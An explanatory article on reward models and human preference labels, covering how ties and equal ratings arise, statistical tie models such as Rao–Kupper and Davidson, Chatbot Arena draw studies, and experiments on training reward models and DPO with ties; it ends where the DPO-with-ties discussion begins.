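# Whether reward models detect quality differences that human labels treat as uniform

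## What is a reward model, and when are human labels uniform?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and scores the response with a single number. Language model developers train reward models on judgements, usually by humans, about which responses are better. They then use the scores wherever asking a person each time would cost too much. Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the set of methods that turned models that only predicted text into assistants like ChatGPT.

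These human judgements are coarse. An annotator may call two answers a tie, give both 6 out of 7, or approve every item in a batch. A reward model still gives each answer its own score, to several decimal places. Do small differences between these scores reflect real differences in quality? And if a developer trains a model only on the higher-scoring answers, why would the model improve?

### From a human choice to a score

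A reward model is trained mostly on comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a record of which response a person chose. For InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine responses to each prompt from best to worst. A full ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, so the roughly 33,000 training prompts in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) produced many times that number of comparisons.

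The network that learns from these pairs is usually a language model with a new final layer, which outputs a single number instead of a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Sizes vary widely. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters, while *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) started from a 72-billion-parameter model and got its best results from a single pass over the preference data.

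An assumption from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, connects the number to the human choice. It has become the default for this job, according to *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026). Under it, the chance that a person prefers response A to response B is a logistic function of the difference in their scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

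Here $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The difference $r(x,A) - r(x,B)$ is the reward gap. If A scores 1.7 and B scores 0.5, the gap is 1.2, and $\sigma(1.2)$ is about 0.77, so the model predicts that about 77 people in 100 would choose A.

The loss, the quantity that training drives down, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person in fact made. With $y_w$ for the winning response and $y_l$ for the losing one, it is

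$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all the pairs. If the annotator chose A, the loss in the example is 0.26, and training widens the gap a little. If the annotator chose B, the loss is 1.46, and training narrows the gap with more than three times the force (0.77 against 0.23, the probability that the model had given to the outcome that did not happen).

The annotator says which response is better, but nobody supplies a correct score for either one. Researchers often discard the strength of the preference too. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert, describes early work at the AI company Anthropic in which annotators marked their preference on an eight-point scale, from much better to much worse. The researchers reduced these ratings to a binary signal before training the reward model.

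The formula uses only the gap between the two scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states as a lemma that adding the same amount to the scores of all the responses to one prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences. For example, scores of 101.7 and 100.5 also give 77%. The comparisons therefore don't determine whether an answer that scores 2.0 on one prompt is better than an answer that scores 1.0 on another. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of value.

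Generative reward models write their verdicts in words. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) notes that they typically give only a yes or no, or a grade on a short scale. These models can therefore produce ties too. The question about decimal scores concerns scalar reward models, whose scores can take any value.

### What developers do with the scores

The best-known use of a reward model is as a target for reinforcement learning. The language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting far from its starting point, because the scores are reliable only for text somewhat similar to the reward model's training data. This stage of InstructGPT's training used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

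A simpler use is to draw several responses to the same prompt, say 16, and return the one with the highest score. This leaves the language model unchanged.

Filtering means keeping only the training examples that a score ranks highest or that pass a threshold. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 method in which a language model generates responses, a reward model ranks them, and the language model trains on the top-ranked ones. Developers also filter preference pairs. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) lists several projects that selected pairs by their reward gap to keep the comparisons that are more reliable under the learned reward model.

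Filtered examples are usually used in one of two training methods. One of them, supervised fine-tuning, trains a language model to reproduce example responses by raising the probability it gives to each token in them. The examples are supposed to be good (OpenAI's *Model optimization* guide calls them "examples of correct responses"), and the basic method doesn't mark any of them as better than another.

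Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues derived its loss from the Bradley–Terry loss by replacing the score with a multiple of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi$ is the response's probability under the model being trained and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under a frozen reference model.

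### Four kinds of uniform label

A label is uniform when it does not distinguish the items under study. This happens in four common ways, which differ in how much information the label carries.

A labeller marks a tie when they compare two responses and don't choose between them, for example because two summaries of the same article cover the same facts equally clearly. The InstructGPT labelling interface encouraged ties whenever two outputs seemed of similar quality, and the instructions for the project's final evaluations also told labellers to mark a tie when they could not tell which of two flawed outputs would do more harm. A tie could therefore mean "equally good" or "I can't tell", an ambiguity that other researchers have studied. The standard Bradley–Terry formula allows only two outcomes, neither of them a tie, and the InstructGPT team dropped the tied pairs before training. Later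 variants, such as those in *Reward Lightning* (2026) and *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024), assign ties their own probability. Some labelling schemes rule out ties by using a scale with an even number of points, which forces the annotator to choose a side even when there is no difference to see.

When annotators rate thousands of answers on a seven-point scale, many answers must get the same rating. Two explanations of photosynthesis can each get 6 out of 7, perhaps from annotators who each saw only one of them. A labeller can still prefer one of two equally rated answers. In the InstructGPT interface, labellers rated each output from 1 to 7 and then ranked all the outputs for that prompt, so the same person could give two outputs a 6 and then rank one above the other.

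Shared approval applies to a set of examples that someone has accepted as good enough to imitate, such as InstructGPT's fine-tuning demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. When the researchers screened candidate labellers, they graded each trial demonstration from 1 to 7 and set a soft cutoff at an average of 6, so acceptable writers could still produce work of differing quality. OpenAI also trained text-davinci-002 on human demonstrations and model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7, according to a discussion of *Update to mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Because those outputs all had the top rating, their scores couldn't be used to tell which were better.

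The fourth kind is the same verdict from a verifier, which need not involve a human. A verifier is an automatic checker, such as an answer match or a unit test, that returns correct or incorrect. If six solutions to an algebra problem all end in the correct answer, 42, all six pass, even if one gets there through two mistakes that cancel out. Zhong and colleagues mention that a model judged by outcome can reach the correct answer by an incorrect path. Outside mathematics, the verdict can capture even less of a response's quality. Lambert gives the example of a prompt for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence must start with the letter g. A program can check the first letters, but a bad poem that follows the rule will still pass.

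In all four cases, the items may differ in latent quality, the underlying quality that the label measures only coarsely. They may also be equal in quality, in which case a reward model's ranking of them doesn't reflect a real quality difference.

### One thousand approved answers

Suppose annotators read 1,000 answers and approve every one. A developer scores the answers with a reward model, fine-tunes a language model on the 500 with the highest scores, and gets a better model than by fine-tuning on all 1,000. The choice of 500 affected the result even though the approvals didn't distinguish between the answers.

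There are three candidate explanations:

- Finer discrimination: the approvals were correct, and the reward model ranks the approved answers by real differences in quality that the approvals did not record.
- Noise reduction: some of the approvals were mistakes, and filtering helped because it removed the bad answers.
- Label artefact: the scores follow length, style or some quirk of the labelling procedure, and selecting for that feature produced the apparent gain.

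The InstructGPT team found that its training labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so any single judgement may reflect an error or an honest difference of taste. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that a labeller may prefer a longer response because it looks more helpful, or favour a confident answer that is wrong. A reward model trained on such choices can also learn to favour length and confidence.

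The explanations can also combine. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 approvals were mistakes and all 50 bad answers landed in the bottom half. The top half would then contain no errors, even if the reward model ordered the other 950 answers no better than chance. Someone who saw only the improved model could easily conclude, wrongly, that the scores reflect fine differences in quality.

There are therefore two separate questions, and the first is whether the scores rank the answers correctly. A researcher could test this directly by showing experts pairs of approved answers, asking which is better, and counting how often the expert's choice has the higher score. Guessing would match the experts half the time. The test needs a stated standard of quality, because people can judge the same answers differently. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes an earlier project whose model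 wrote summaries that the labellers considered high-quality and the researchers considered fairly poor. A reward model could rank those summaries well by one group's standard and badly by the other's.

The other question is whether training on the top-scored answers helps, which only a training run can settle. A fair test would compare training on the top 500 with training on a matched random subset (500 answers drawn at random from the same 1,000), so that the size of the training set doesn't affect the result.

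A correct ranking does not guarantee a training gain. The differences in quality may be too slight for fine-tuning to pass on, or the discarded half may have covered kinds of prompt that the kept half lacks. If the 1,000 answers respond to 1,000 different prompts, the developer also has to compare scores across prompts, which the Bradley–Terry loss does not train the reward model to do. A reward model could rank every pair of answers to the same prompt correctly and still select a top half that over-represents some kinds of prompt. InstructGPT is a mild example from reinforcement learning. A reward model with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower loss on held-out comparisons than one with 6 billion, but in preliminary experiments the smaller one led to equally strong language models.

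A training gain does not show that the ranking was correct, either. The 50 mistaken approvals would be enough to produce a gain. A reward model that scored answers by length alone would also produce one if the people judging the final model liked long answers.

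## What does an equal label say about quality?

A reward model can rank two tied answers correctly only if one of them is better, and the tie leaves that open. Suppose an annotator compares two answers to a question about getting red wine out of a wool carpet, and marks them as equal. This could have come about in at least five ways:

- No difference exists. Both answers give the same steps in nearly the same words.
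- A difference exists, but it is too small for the annotator to notice. One answer has a slightly clearer opening sentence.
- Each answer is better in a different respect. One is easier to follow, and the other warns that bleach damages wool.
- The annotator did not look closely. One answer recommends bleach in its fourth step, and the annotator stopped reading at the third.
- Several annotators disagreed, and their average came out level.

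If the annotator missed a difference in quality between two answers, one is better, and a reward model might detect that. If one answer is clearer and the other safer, which is better depends on how much weight clarity and safety get.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes indifference, where a person judges two things equal in value, from incomplete preference, where the person has no ranking of them. More information or reflection sometimes completes the ranking. In other cases, the person can't compare the options' advantages. The entry's example is someone who can't say whether they would prefer the destruction of the pyramids in Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. An annotation form that offers "equal" but not "I can't say" records all of these people's answers in the same way.

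A small improvement can help to tell the cases apart. If two answers are exactly equal, then adding a useful tip to one of them should make it the better one. An annotator who is torn between clarity and safety will probably still be torn after the tip. (The tip has to be large enough for the annotator to notice.)

Averaging can produce a tie even if no annotator reported one. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked three to five annotators to compare each pair of responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale had no zero, to discourage neutral answers. The researchers then averaged the three most similar judgements for each pair and rounded the result. For example, two votes of −1 and one of 1 average to about −0.33, which rounds to 0. Overall, 22% of the pairs ended up with a preference of 0, all because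 annotators disagreed about which response was better.

### Differences too small to notice

Theories of preference usually assume that indifference is transitive, meaning that if A is as good as B, and B is as good as C, then A is as good as C. *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956) drops this assumption because people can't perceive arbitrarily small differences in value.

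*Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (Suzuki, 2010) quotes his example, in which a person prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. Someone prepares 401 cups. The first has one cube of sugar, and each of the others has a hundredth of a cube more than the cup before it. The person can't taste the difference between any two neighbouring cups, so they are indifferent between them, but they still prefer the first cup to the last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells the example with 1,000 cups and one grain of sugar added each time.

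A simple version of the theory has a fixed threshold:

$$x \succ y \quad \text{if and only if} \quad u(x) > u(y) + \delta$$

$u$ is an option's value to the person, and $\delta$ is the just noticeable difference. The person prefers $x$ to $y$ only when the value of $x$ is greater by more than $\delta$, and treats them as equal when their values differ by $\delta$ or less.

Suppose an annotator with a threshold of 0.5 compares three answers, A, B and C, whose latent quality is 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8. The annotator calls A and B equal, calls B and C equal, and prefers C to A. The preference for C over A shows that the three answers are not equally good, which the two ties alone would not reveal. It also means that C is more than 0.5 above A. Since B is within 0.5 of C, B must be better than A, and since B is within 0.5 of A, B must be worse than C. The three judgements together therefore give the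 full order, even though the annotator couldn't see a difference between A and B or between B and C. This works only if the annotator is consistent and the threshold stays the same.

The Bradley–Terry model has no threshold. A reward gap of 0.1 means that people choose the better answer 52.5% of the time, so a small difference would show up eventually if enough people had to choose. "Enough" is a lot of people, though. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a rule of thumb for a 90% chance of detecting a preference at the usual 5% significance level:

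$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{m^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of judgements that aren't ties and $m$ is the preference margin, the distance between the win rate and 50%. For a win rate of 52.5%, $m$ is 0.025 and $n$ is about 4,200. Most datasets have a handful of judgements per pair. If three annotators can't agree which of two answers is better, that is very weak evidence that the answers are equal.

### When chatbot users declare a draw

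Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models, has collected many ties. A user sends a query to two anonymous models, then picks the better response or declares a tie. The usual rating systems treat a tie as they would in chess, as a sign that the two models are about equally strong.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, suspected that draws had more to do with the query. They sampled 3,000 battles and had GPT-4.1 rate each query from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely for queries rated 0 for difficulty, and 1.35 times as likely for those rated 0 for subjectivity. If 35% of battles normally end in a draw, a risk ratio of 1.37 would raise that to about 48%. The likely reason is that any decent model can answer a very easy query and a very objective query has a single right answer, so there is little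 reason to prefer one response over the other, as when two models both reply that the capital of France is Paris.

The effect appeared only at the extremes. The other ratings made no significant difference, except that the most subjective queries had fewer draws. Since a language model rated the queries, the result depends on which queries it rated as easy.

Tang and colleagues also checked whether closely matched models draw more often. They sorted about 106,000 battles by the difference between the two models' overall ratings and found that this difference barely mattered. The risk ratio for a draw stayed close to 1 except in the tenth of battles with the widest rating differences, where it fell to between 0.89 and 0.96.

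Lee found what looks like the opposite, that more evenly matched models tended to tie more often. Across pairs of models with at least 200 non-tied judgements on Chatbot Arena, the correlation between tie rate and preference margin was −0.575. The median tie rate was 11.4% overall and 21.1% among near-even pairs, those with a margin of 0.1 or less.

Both results can be true, partly because they concern different units. The outcome of a single battle depends heavily on the query, whereas a total over hundreds of battles averages out the queries and reflects how similar the two models are. For example, if one pair of models ties in 21% of its battles and another pair ties in 11%, with the same number of battles each, their totals clearly differ. But for a single battle, the correlation between which pair is playing and whether it ends in a tie is only about 0.14, and the best guess for either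 pair is still "no tie".

I don't think this is the whole explanation, because Tang and colleagues also averaged over many battles when they sorted them by rating difference. If close pairs had almost twice as many ties, the risk ratio for the closest battles should have been well above 1.

Differences in data and measures probably explain the rest. Lee measured how close two models were by their record against each other, while Tang and colleagues used general ratings. A model can still beat another with a similar rating most of the time. Draws were also more common in Tang and colleagues' datasets, at 30–40% of battles, about three times Lee's median.

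Lee's sample is also small. His main analysis has only 34 pairs, six of them near-even, so the correlation of −0.575 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.77 to −0.29. Its direction is at least consistent with the slightly lower draw rate that Tang and colleagues found among the most unequal models.

For a reward model, the query is the more useful clue to whether two answers with equal labels differ in quality. Two tied answers to a trivial factual question are probably equally good, while two long tied answers to a hard question are more likely to differ.

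### Crowding at the top of a rating scale

Ratings also produce equal labels because each grade covers a range of quality. On HelpSteer2's helpfulness scale, which runs from 0 to 4, an answer with a 3 is supposed to be better than the 2s and worse than the 4s, which limits how much two 3s can differ. The top grade has no upper limit, so a good answer and a much better one can both get a 4. As language models improve, more of their answers reach the top grade, and the ratings stop separating them.

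The number of pairs that a scale can't order grows quickly as more answers share a grade. Suppose 400 of 1,000 answers get the top grade and 300 get the one below. The top group contains 79,800 pairs and the next contains 44,850, together about a quarter of all pairs in the set.

In HelpSteer2, about 27% of response pairs had equal helpfulness ratings. The second response was rated higher in 39.3% of pairs and the first in 33.9%. Wang and colleagues had both ratings and direct comparisons for the same responses. In the comparisons, annotators preferred one response overall in 45.5% of the equally rated pairs. The researchers concluded that comparisons can separate responses more finely than ratings do.

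That may be true, but the 45.5% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the annotators had to pick a side. If they had all tossed a coin between "slightly better" for one response and "slightly better" for the other, three annotators would have agreed a quarter of the time. With four annotators, keeping the three most similar judgements would have produced an overall preference in 62.5% of pairs, and with five it would have done so every time. Guessing could account for much of the figure. Having a second group of annotators judge the same pairs could settle this, since real preferences would be more likely to recur than guesses.

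### What training pipelines do with ties

The simplest way to handle ties is to discard them, as the InstructGPT team did. Wang and colleagues likewise left out the 22% of pairs with an overall preference of 0, reasoning that such uncertain preferences might add noise. A discarded tie puts no constraint on the scores the reward model gives the two responses. According to *Reward Lightning*, a paper on video generation, the standard Bradley–Terry model often gives tied pairs sizeable reward gaps.

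Another treatment is to count a tie as half a win for each response. With $d$ for the reward gap, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-d)$$

This is lowest when $d$ is zero, so training pulls the two scores together. The strength of the pull is $\sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}$, which is 0.27 for a gap of 1.2 and only 0.025 for a gap of 0.1. Half-wins therefore shrink large gaps much more than small ones. That is reasonable if the responses the annotator tied differ only slightly, but harmful if the annotator overlooked something serious like the bleach.

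*RENEW* (2026) compares discarding ties with counting them as half-wins, for models that predict what will happen next in simple puzzles. The effect was small and inconsistent. In the box-pushing game Sokoban, including ties reduced prediction error from 0.115 to 0.086 for a baseline method but raised it from 0.078 to 0.085 for the paper's own method, with margins of error around 0.02. An automatic judge supplied the preferences and declared a tie only when two predictions had exactly the same error, so the experiment had no ties between predictions of different quality, the kind that matters most with human annotators.

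Leaderboard designers also have to choose how to treat draws. Chatbot Arena counts a draw as a win plus a loss, which pulls the two models' ratings closer together. When Tang and colleagues ignored draws in four rating systems, predictions of later battles, including draws, improved by a relative 0.5% to 3.0% on average. Leaving out the same number of battles at random made no difference, so the gain didn't come from using less data. This suggests that many draws carry little information about which model is better.

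A reward model that gives ties their own probability, like the one in *Reward Lightning*, learns to score tied responses similarly while keeping large gaps for clear wins.

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) make ties on purpose in *Selective Tie Learning*. They change the surface features of a preferred response while keeping the substance approximately the same, pair the new version with the original, and pick the "winner" at random. Since each version wins half the time, training on these pairs discourages the model from relying on features such as length. A pair has no effect if the model already scores both versions equally, so one of their methods selects the pairs with the largest score gaps. Their selection methods reduced reliance on surface features about as much as random selection did, with fewer ties.

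Moya and colleagues can treat a large gap as a mistake because they built the pairs to be equal in substance. A tie from a human annotator doesn't guarantee that equality. A large gap on a tied pair could mean that the reward model is responding to a surface feature, or that it has detected a real difference that the annotator missed. A developer who trains every such gap towards zero will remove the model's sensitivity to both.

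## How can a model learn finer distinctions than its labels record?

A reward model fits one set of parameters to all of its training data, so its scores for two tied answers depend on much more than the tie. Three kinds of information can separate them:

- Comparisons with other answers can put the tied answers at different points on the same scale.
- Disagreement between labels can reveal a small difference, because the better answer should win slightly more often.
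- Pretraining, the language model's original training on large amounts of text, can supply knowledge that no annotator wrote down.

### Comparisons with other answers

Under Luce's threshold theory, judgements that involve a third answer can reveal which of two tied answers is better. Developers rarely collect such judgements for a single prompt, but they don't have to, because the reward model is a single function that scores answers to every prompt. If annotators on other prompts rejected an answer that recommended steel wool for a non-stick pan and another that recommended hot water for a silk shirt, the reward model can learn to give destructive cleaning advice a lower score. It can then score the wool carpet answer that recommended bleach below the answer it tied with.

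The comparisons in the data limit which distinctions a model can learn this way. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the example of a dataset in which every rejected response is obviously bad. Such data may teach coarse preferences about format or refusals, but not subtle truthfulness. Even a thousand pairs that set a fluent answer against gibberish would not teach a model which of two fluent answers is accurate.

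Coarse labels can still produce useful training pairs. *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for generated video, uses labels with only two values and pairs good videos with bad ones across prompts. The labels don't rank one good video above another, but the reward model can score them differently depending on how much each resembles the bad ones.

More detailed ratings can also reveal differences between outputs that tie overall. *EditReward* (2025), on image editing, notes that one of two tied images may follow the instruction better while the other looks better. It turns such a tie into two training pairs, each naming a different image as the winner for its strength, and reports smoother training and more consistent gains on validation data. If both pairs trained a single overall score, they would cancel out, as if each image had won half the time. To learn the trade-off, a model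 needs some way to separate the two kinds of quality.

### Disagreement between labels

The statisticians Rao and Kupper extended the Bradley–Terry model to ties in 1967. Like Luce, they assumed that judges miss small differences, but they also assumed that judges perceive the reward gap with some random error, so the same pair of answers can get different labels on different occasions. The judge prefers A if the perceived gap is above a threshold $\alpha$, prefers B if it is below $-\alpha$, and otherwise calls a tie.

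With $d = r(x,A) - r(x,B)$ for the reward gap and $\nu = e^{\alpha}$ for the tie parameter, *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* writes the Rao–Kupper probabilities as

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(d - \alpha), \qquad P(A \sim B) = (\nu^2 - 1)\,\sigma(d - \alpha)\,\sigma(-d - \alpha)$$

where $A \sim B$ means a tie. The chance that B wins is $\sigma(-d - \alpha)$. When $\nu = 1$, ties disappear and the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. When $\nu = 3$, two equally good answers tie half the time.

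Davidson proposed another extension in 1970. He wanted to keep a property of the Bradley–Terry model that Rao and Kupper had given up, namely that the ratio of A's wins to B's wins depends only on the two scores and equals $e^{d}$. He also made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. With $\eta$ as the tie parameter, this gives

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d} + 2\eta e^{-d/2}}, \qquad P(A \sim B) = \frac{2\eta e^{-d/2}}{1 + e^{-d} + 2\eta e^{-d/2}}$$

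Here $\eta = 1$ makes equally good answers tie half the time.

Suppose answer A scores 1.0 and answer B scores 0.5. The three models predict these labels:

| Model | A wins | B wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 62% | 38% | – |
| Rao–Kupper, $\nu = 3$ | 35% | 17% | 48% |
| Davidson, $\eta = 1$ | 32% | 19% | 49% |

Under the Rao–Kupper model, the most likely single label is "equal", even though A is better. Three labels help a little: A gets more wins than B 53% of the time, B gets more than A 19% of the time, and they come out level in the remaining 28%. With a hundred labels, the expected result is about 35 wins for A, 17 for B and 48 ties, and A finishes ahead more than 99% of the time. (Statistical significance takes longer. By Lee's rule of thumb, this pair would need about 160 labels, of which 83 or so would not be ties.)

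The method depends on noise in the annotators' judgments. If every annotator had the same fixed threshold and perceived the gap without error, all hundred labels would be "equal", and hiring more annotators would not reveal the order.

A reward model can detect small quality differences without repeated labels for each pair, because it can pool labels from different pairs. Suppose that in each of 10,000 pairs, one answer has a slightly clearer opening sentence, which creates a reward gap of 0.1 in its favor. With one forced choice per pair, the clearer answer should win about 5,250 times. That is five standard deviations above the 5,000 wins expected by chance, so the pattern is detectable. A similarly slight preference among labelers for longer answers would be just as detectable.

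Even with pooling, some small differences in score are meaningless. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) cites earlier work that trained ten reward models on Anthropic's preference data. One prompt asked for help with an outdoor running routine. Both responses were short questions, one about what kind of running the user was interested in and the other about what kind of program they wanted. The ten models' reward gaps averaged 0.0027, with a standard deviation of 0.22. For a pair like this, the gap from any one model mostly reflects chance variation in its training.

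### A tie has no direction

A tie is evidence that the gap between two answers is small, but not of which answer is better. In the Rao–Kupper model, the probability of a tie includes the product $\sigma(d - \alpha)\,\sigma(-d - \alpha)$. Swapping the answers changes the sign of $d$, which swaps the two factors and leaves their product unchanged. A and B therefore tie 48% of the time whether A is 0.5 above B or 0.5 below it. Davidson's model has the same symmetry.

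Training on ties pulls the two responses' scores together. In the Rao–Kupper model, the strength of the pull equals the difference between the responses' chances of winning, which is 0.19 for a score gap of 0.5. In Davidson's model, the pull is half the difference between the chances of winning under that model, or 0.06 for the same gap.

Ties don't erase the order if the model also has wins to learn from. Suppose a reward model has already reached the correct gap of 0.5 and now trains on a hundred typical labels. A's wins push the gap up by a total of 22.9, B's wins push it down by 14.0, and the ties pull it down by 8.9. These changes cancel, so the gap stays at 0.5. The wins determine which answer scores higher, and the ties keep the gap from growing too large.

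The treatment of ties therefore affects the size of the learned gap. If a developer discards the ties and fits a plain Bradley–Terry model to the wins, the gap comes out at 0.75 instead of 0.5. If the developer makes annotators pick a winner and they toss a coin whenever they can't tell, it comes out at 0.38. Liu, Ge and Zhu derive the general formula for the coin toss:

$$\hat{d} = d + \log\frac{2\nu + (1 + \nu^2)e^{-d}}{1 + \nu^2 + 2\nu e^{-d}}$$

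where $\hat{d}$ is the learned gap. The correction always has the opposite sign to $d$ and is never large enough to reverse it. With a tie parameter of 3, small gaps shrink by about a quarter, and no gap shrinks by more than 0.51. Both treatments give the wrong gap but the right order, at least with unlimited data.

Liu, Ge and Zhu also tried to undo the shrinkage during training. With a tie parameter of 5, their correction raised a very small language model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs from 53.3% to 60.4%. A larger model trained with the correction beat one trained with plain DPO in 55.8% of decided comparisons according to one automatic judge and 53.7% according to another. These gains are modest, and no human judged the responses.

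*SoliReward* gives a separate reason to include ties. Training only on wins and losses keeps pushing the scores of winners and losers apart, which can leave a few outputs with extremely high scores. A video generator later trained against the reward model can then learn to produce those outputs, whether or not people like them.

### Labels that are right on average

A large set of labels reveals the order of two answers only if the average label preserves it. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, turn this into a formal condition. Let $Z$ be 1 if an annotator prefers A, 0 if they prefer B, and 0.5 if they choose "same". The condition is

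$$\mathbb{E}[Z \mid x, A, B] = P(A \succ B \mid x)$$

The left side is the average label, and the right side is the share of the whole population that prefers A.

Suppose 80% of people prefer A. On a form with only two options, 80% of labels should be "A is better" and 20% "B is better", which averages 0.8. On a form with a third option, 60% "A is better" and 40% "same" also averages 0.8, since $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. So does a mixture of 70% "A is better", 20% "same" and 10% "B is better". The researchers train with the Bradley–Terry loss, weighting each outcome by the label:

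$$\mathcal{L} = -Z\log\sigma(d) - (1 - Z)\log\sigma(-d)$$

The average loss is lowest when $\sigma(d)$ equals the average label, so all three sets of labels lead to the same gap, $\log 4 \approx 1.39$.

Now suppose the annotators always choose "same" unless they think at least nine people in ten would agree on a winner. Every label for the 80–20 pair is then 0.5, and the loss is lowest at a gap of zero. A pair that splits people 60 to 40 also gets only 0.5s, so collecting more labels won't distinguish the two pairs or show which answer is better in either.

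Annotators who follow the Rao–Kupper model fall between these two cases. In the example with a gap of 0.5, their average label is about 0.59, compared with a Bradley–Terry probability of 0.62. Treating their ties as 0.5 shrinks the gap but keeps the order. Liu, Pan and colleagues think the Rao–Kupper model is needlessly complicated for reward models, because it adds a parameter to tune and a reward model doesn't have to predict ties. That argument is reasonable if a developer only wants a ranking, but one who also relies on the size of the gap has to know how the annotators use the "same" option.

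The researchers call their condition the wisdom of the crowd, after a 1907 report on a competition to guess the weight of an ox. The 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. The average was accurate because the guesses that were too high offset those that were too low. If every annotator calls small differences "same", their errors all move the label towards 0.5, and averaging can't remove them.

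Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest defining the labels numerically in the annotators' instructions. For example, "slightly better" could mean that 75% of the population would prefer the response. This gives annotators the same target, but it requires them to estimate other people's opinions.

If the condition holds, finer labels contain less noise. In the 80–20 example, two-option labels have a variance of 0.16, while the 60–40 mix of "better" and "same" has a variance of 0.06. According to the conference summary of *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, an annotator who finds two answers equal but must choose one adds noise whichever they choose. The paper proves that finer labels lower the model's Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily it can fit random noise. Lower complexity gives a tighter guarantee on the model's performance on new data.

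### Experiments with finer labels and more ties

To test the theory, Liu, Pan and colleagues simulated the annotators. They scored the pairs in a public preference dataset with a reward model of 27 billion parameters, converted each reward gap into a probability, and drew labels from that probability at several levels of detail. They then trained two much smaller reward models on the labels, one from the Llama family with 1 billion parameters and one from the Gemma family with 2 billion. Accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs from other sources, rose as the labels became finer:

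| Training labels | Llama, 1 billion | Gemma, 2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels (with "same") | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding the "same" option. The finer labels mainly helped with unfamiliar data. On held-out pairs from the original dataset, every version scored between 93.3% and 94.0%, and the differences were about as large as the variation between training runs.

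In another experiment, the researchers kept the number of training pairs at 32,768 and changed the share of ties:

| Share of ties | Llama, same dataset | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, same dataset | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% | 76.6% | 93.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 93.4% | 76.7% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 93.4% | 75.5% | 95.3% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 92.7% | 77.5% | 95.2% | 82.4% |
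| 100% | 34.3% | 44.2% | 48.1% | 49.3% |

On the original dataset, every mixture of wins and ties did slightly better than wins alone. On RewardBench, three of the six mixtures did better and three worse. Ties had a much clearer effect on the size of the gaps. Gemma's cross-entropy loss, which heavily penalises confident wrong predictions, fell from 6.48 with no ties to 0.60 with 25% ties. A model that predicted 50% for every pair would score 0.69. Without ties, Gemma ranked most pairs correctly but was far too confident when it was wrong.

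When 75% of the pairs were ties, only 8,192 pairs had a winner, yet accuracy barely changed. Either the ties contributed something useful, or the 8,192 pairs with a winner were nearly enough on their own. The researchers argue that discarding the ties would make the results worse because it leaves less data. Training on only the pairs with a winner would settle this.

The researchers drew the simulation's labels to satisfy the right-on-average condition, which human annotators' labels may not. They also took the "true" preferences from another reward model, so the experiment shows that a small model can recover a large model's preferences from coarse labels, but not that it can recover human preferences.

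### Training a language model on near-ties

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) requires a winner for every pair, so developers who use it usually discard the close ones. For Llama 3, Meta's team kept only the pairs in which one response was labelled "better" or "significantly better". *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen et al.) tests the effect of keeping close pairs, comparing ordinary DPO with two versions that replace the Bradley–Terry formula with Rao–Kupper or Davidson, which allow for ties.

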